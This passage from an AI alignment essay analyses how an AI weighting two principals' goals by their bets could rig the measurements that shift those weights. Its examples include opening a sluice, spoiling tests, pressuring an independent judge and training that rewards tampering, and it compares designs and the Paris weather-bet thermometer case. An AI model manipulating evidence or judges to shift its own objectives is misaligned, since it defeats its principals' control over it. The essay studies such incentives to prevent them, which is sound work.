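For some questions, no second measurement is available. If Alice and Bob bet on a pilot study and the AI works unusually hard on it, nobody can observe how the study would have gone with ordinary effort. The problem gets worse over time. After an AI has run a business for ten years, any account of how the business would have done without it is mostly guesswork.

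Somebody must also choose the default, and that choice can decide how much influence each principal gets. Armstrong and colleagues built the second agent in their simulation this way, with a default of walking east to its mother. A default of walking west would have put its father in charge. Alice and Bob would have to agree on which gauges the default policy reads and when, because that determines which of their disagreements can change the weights.

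Armstrong and colleagues also point out that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, developers have to settle many details rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" or as a "parent". But if developers cannot change the process later, they cannot correct their own mistakes in it. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise could be nearly unriggable and still easy to modify.

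### Planning as if the weights will never change

Everitt and Hutter discuss agents that choose each action by their present goals and ignore the possibility that those goals will change. In the Alice and Bob example, an AI designed this way would update its weights after each reading but always plan as though the current ones were permanent. Before the reading, both weights are 0.5. Leaving the river alone and funding Alice's project scores 5, and opening the sluice first scores 4, so the AI leaves the sluice shut.

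This AI doesn't take any change in its weights into account, so it has no reason to restrict its future choices, unlike the AI that opened the sluice to stop itself from funding Bob's project later.

The design also removes the AI's motive to look at the gauge. The AI plans to fund Alice's project whatever the reading, so by its own calculation the reading is worthless, and it wouldn't check if checking cost even 0.01. It has no reason to wait for the reading either, so any small penalty for delay would lead it to fund Alice's project at once. Bob expected 1.8 from the bet and would get nothing. One improvement is that the same AI would never pay to see the colour of a cake.

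How much useful curiosity this removes depends on where the AI gets its facts. Suppose Alice thinks the dam is sound and Bob thinks it is about to burst. An AI with its own forecast would inspect the dam, because doing so would improve its forecast and everybody wants to avoid a flood. An AI that relies only on Alice's and Bob's models of the world, as under the exact rule, would learn from an inspection only by shifting weight between them. If it plans as though those weights are permanent, it has no reason to inspect.

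Developers could make up for the missing motive by arranging the readings themselves, for instance by having someone read the gauge and report to the AI before it may fund anything. Alice and Bob would then get their bet. The AI might still waste effort, for example by preparing for Alice's project before the reading and abandoning the work if the reading is low.

The AI could still shift weight by accident. Suppose that opening the sluice watered some gardens, so that Alice and Bob each gained 0.1 instead of losing 1. The AI would open it to water the gardens, even though it forecast that Bob's expected utility would fall from 1 to 0.12 because he would lose his project if the reading were high. The AI would have no incentive to take weight away from Bob, but it would not count the loss of his project against opening the sluice.

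Ordinary training could also undo the design. Suppose developers score each run by the starting weights, but let the AI fund projects by the weights it has after the reading. Runs with the sluice open would then average 3.96, and runs with it shut would average 3. A system trained on these results would learn to open the sluice, even though nothing in the training required it to think ahead about its weights. The protection holds only if the AI evaluates the sluice by what it would do under its present weights, not by what it actually does next.

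### Events beyond the AI's reach

The last design changes the weights only in response to a short list of events that the AI cannot affect, and an independent party judges the results. Alice and Bob might bet on the reading of a gauge well upstream of the sluice, and have a hydrologist read it on a date they fixed in advance. Opening the sluice would then lower the AI's score from 5.4 to 4.4 without changing the reading. Because Alice and Bob choose the events and the dates, the AI also can't run only the tests it expects Alice to win, or stop measuring when she is ahead.

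The suspected tampering with the thermometer at Charles de Gaulle Airport shows why the instrument has to be out of reach too. Bettors can't change the weather in Paris, but someone may have been able to change what one sensor recorded. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the station's readings jumped on the evenings of April 6 and April 15. On April 15, the temperature had begun to fall from its afternoon high when it rose from 16.9 to 21.9 degrees Celsius in 12 minutes, and the humidity plunged at about the same time. Contracts for those two days drew roughly $1.4 million in bets.

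Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* reports that the sensor stood on a public road and quotes a statement referring to "physical findings on one of our instruments". The police investigation was still open at the end of August, according to Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026).

On April 19, the betting site Polymarket switched its Paris temperature bets from a suspect thermometer to one at Le Bourget Airport, which left the bets dependent on a single thermometer. Its rule for August 7, as reproduced on Orrery's *Highest temperature in Paris on August 7?*, still relied on the Le Bourget station alone.

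In March 2026, before the Paris case, staff at the US regulator had already asked for more than that in an advisory on prediction markets. According to the law firm Willkie, exchanges must not list contracts that are "readily susceptible to manipulation", must identify their data sources, and should take particular care over outcomes that one person or a small group controls. But the Paris bets took place on Polymarket's overseas exchange, which NPR describes as unregulated.

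Kalshi, a rival exchange, has since adopted a better safeguard, though Claims Journal does not report that the Paris case prompted it. Under a deal announced in August, The Weather Company compares each reading with nearby stations and weather models, and screens out physically implausible values, before Kalshi uses the data to settle a bet. A check like this would probably have caught the Paris spike, which no other station in the area recorded.

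The check would not catch the AI opening the sluice. Doing so raises the river, so every gauge downstream would match, and a model that included the extra water would predict the same readings. Only distance protects Bob against true readings that the AI has caused, because comparing instruments exposes only false ones.

An independent judge can also be pressured. Insurance Journal mentions an Israeli journalist who said Polymarket users pressed him to change a story about missile strikes. An AI with an interest in the result could try the same on the hydrologist. A list of events that an AI can't affect today may also become outdated, since a more capable or better-equipped AI can affect more of the world.

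The main drawback is that Alice and Bob may not disagree much about the events on the list. Suppose Alice gives the distant gauge a 70% chance of showing "high" and Bob gives it 30%. A low reading raises Bob's weight to 0.7, short of the 5/6 he needs, so the AI funds Alice's project whatever the gauge shows and Bob has no reason to join. With two independent readings of this kind, two lows would raise his weight to about 0.84 and win him the money. A longer list can therefore make up for weaker disagreements, but each event on it also needs a trustworthy instrument and a trustworthy judge.

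### Comparing the designs

The hydrologist's gauge and planning by present weights work better together. An AI that planned by its present weights would have no motive to tamper with the gauge even if it could reach it, and the hydrologist's schedule would supply the readings that such an AI has no reason to seek. This pairing is easier to trust than the corrected score or counterfactual settlement because it doesn't depend on the AI forecasting honestly. Its drawback is that most of what Alice and Bob disagree about would never affect the weights.

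In the table, a *divisive observation* is one that is useful only for settling a disagreement between the principals, such as looking at the colour of the cake.

| Design | Steering | Divisive observations | Gains from betting | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | None | None | Lost, except in an exact tie | A forecast that the AI can use for everyone |
| A forecast for every action | Less, but the AI may still spoil a test or exploit an unforeseen action | The AI seeks those it expects the principal who is cheap to satisfy to win | Kept, unless the AI spoils the test | Each principal's probabilities for every reading after every action |
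| Corrected score | None based on the AI's private knowledge; some if one principal alone believes an action will work | The AI pays for them | Kept in full | An accurate and honest forecast of what the AI's actions will cause |
| Counterfactual settlement | None, if someone can observe or honestly estimate the default result | Only those the default policy would make | Kept for bets that the default policy would settle | A default policy, and what would have happened under it |
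| Planning as if the weights will never change | No motive, but accidental shifts remain | The AI doesn't seek them | Kept only if readings arrive without the AI's effort | The present weights, and someone to arrange the readings |
| Events beyond the AI's reach | None, while the events, instruments and judge stay out of reach | Only those on the agreed list | Kept only for events on the list | A list of safe events and an independent judge |
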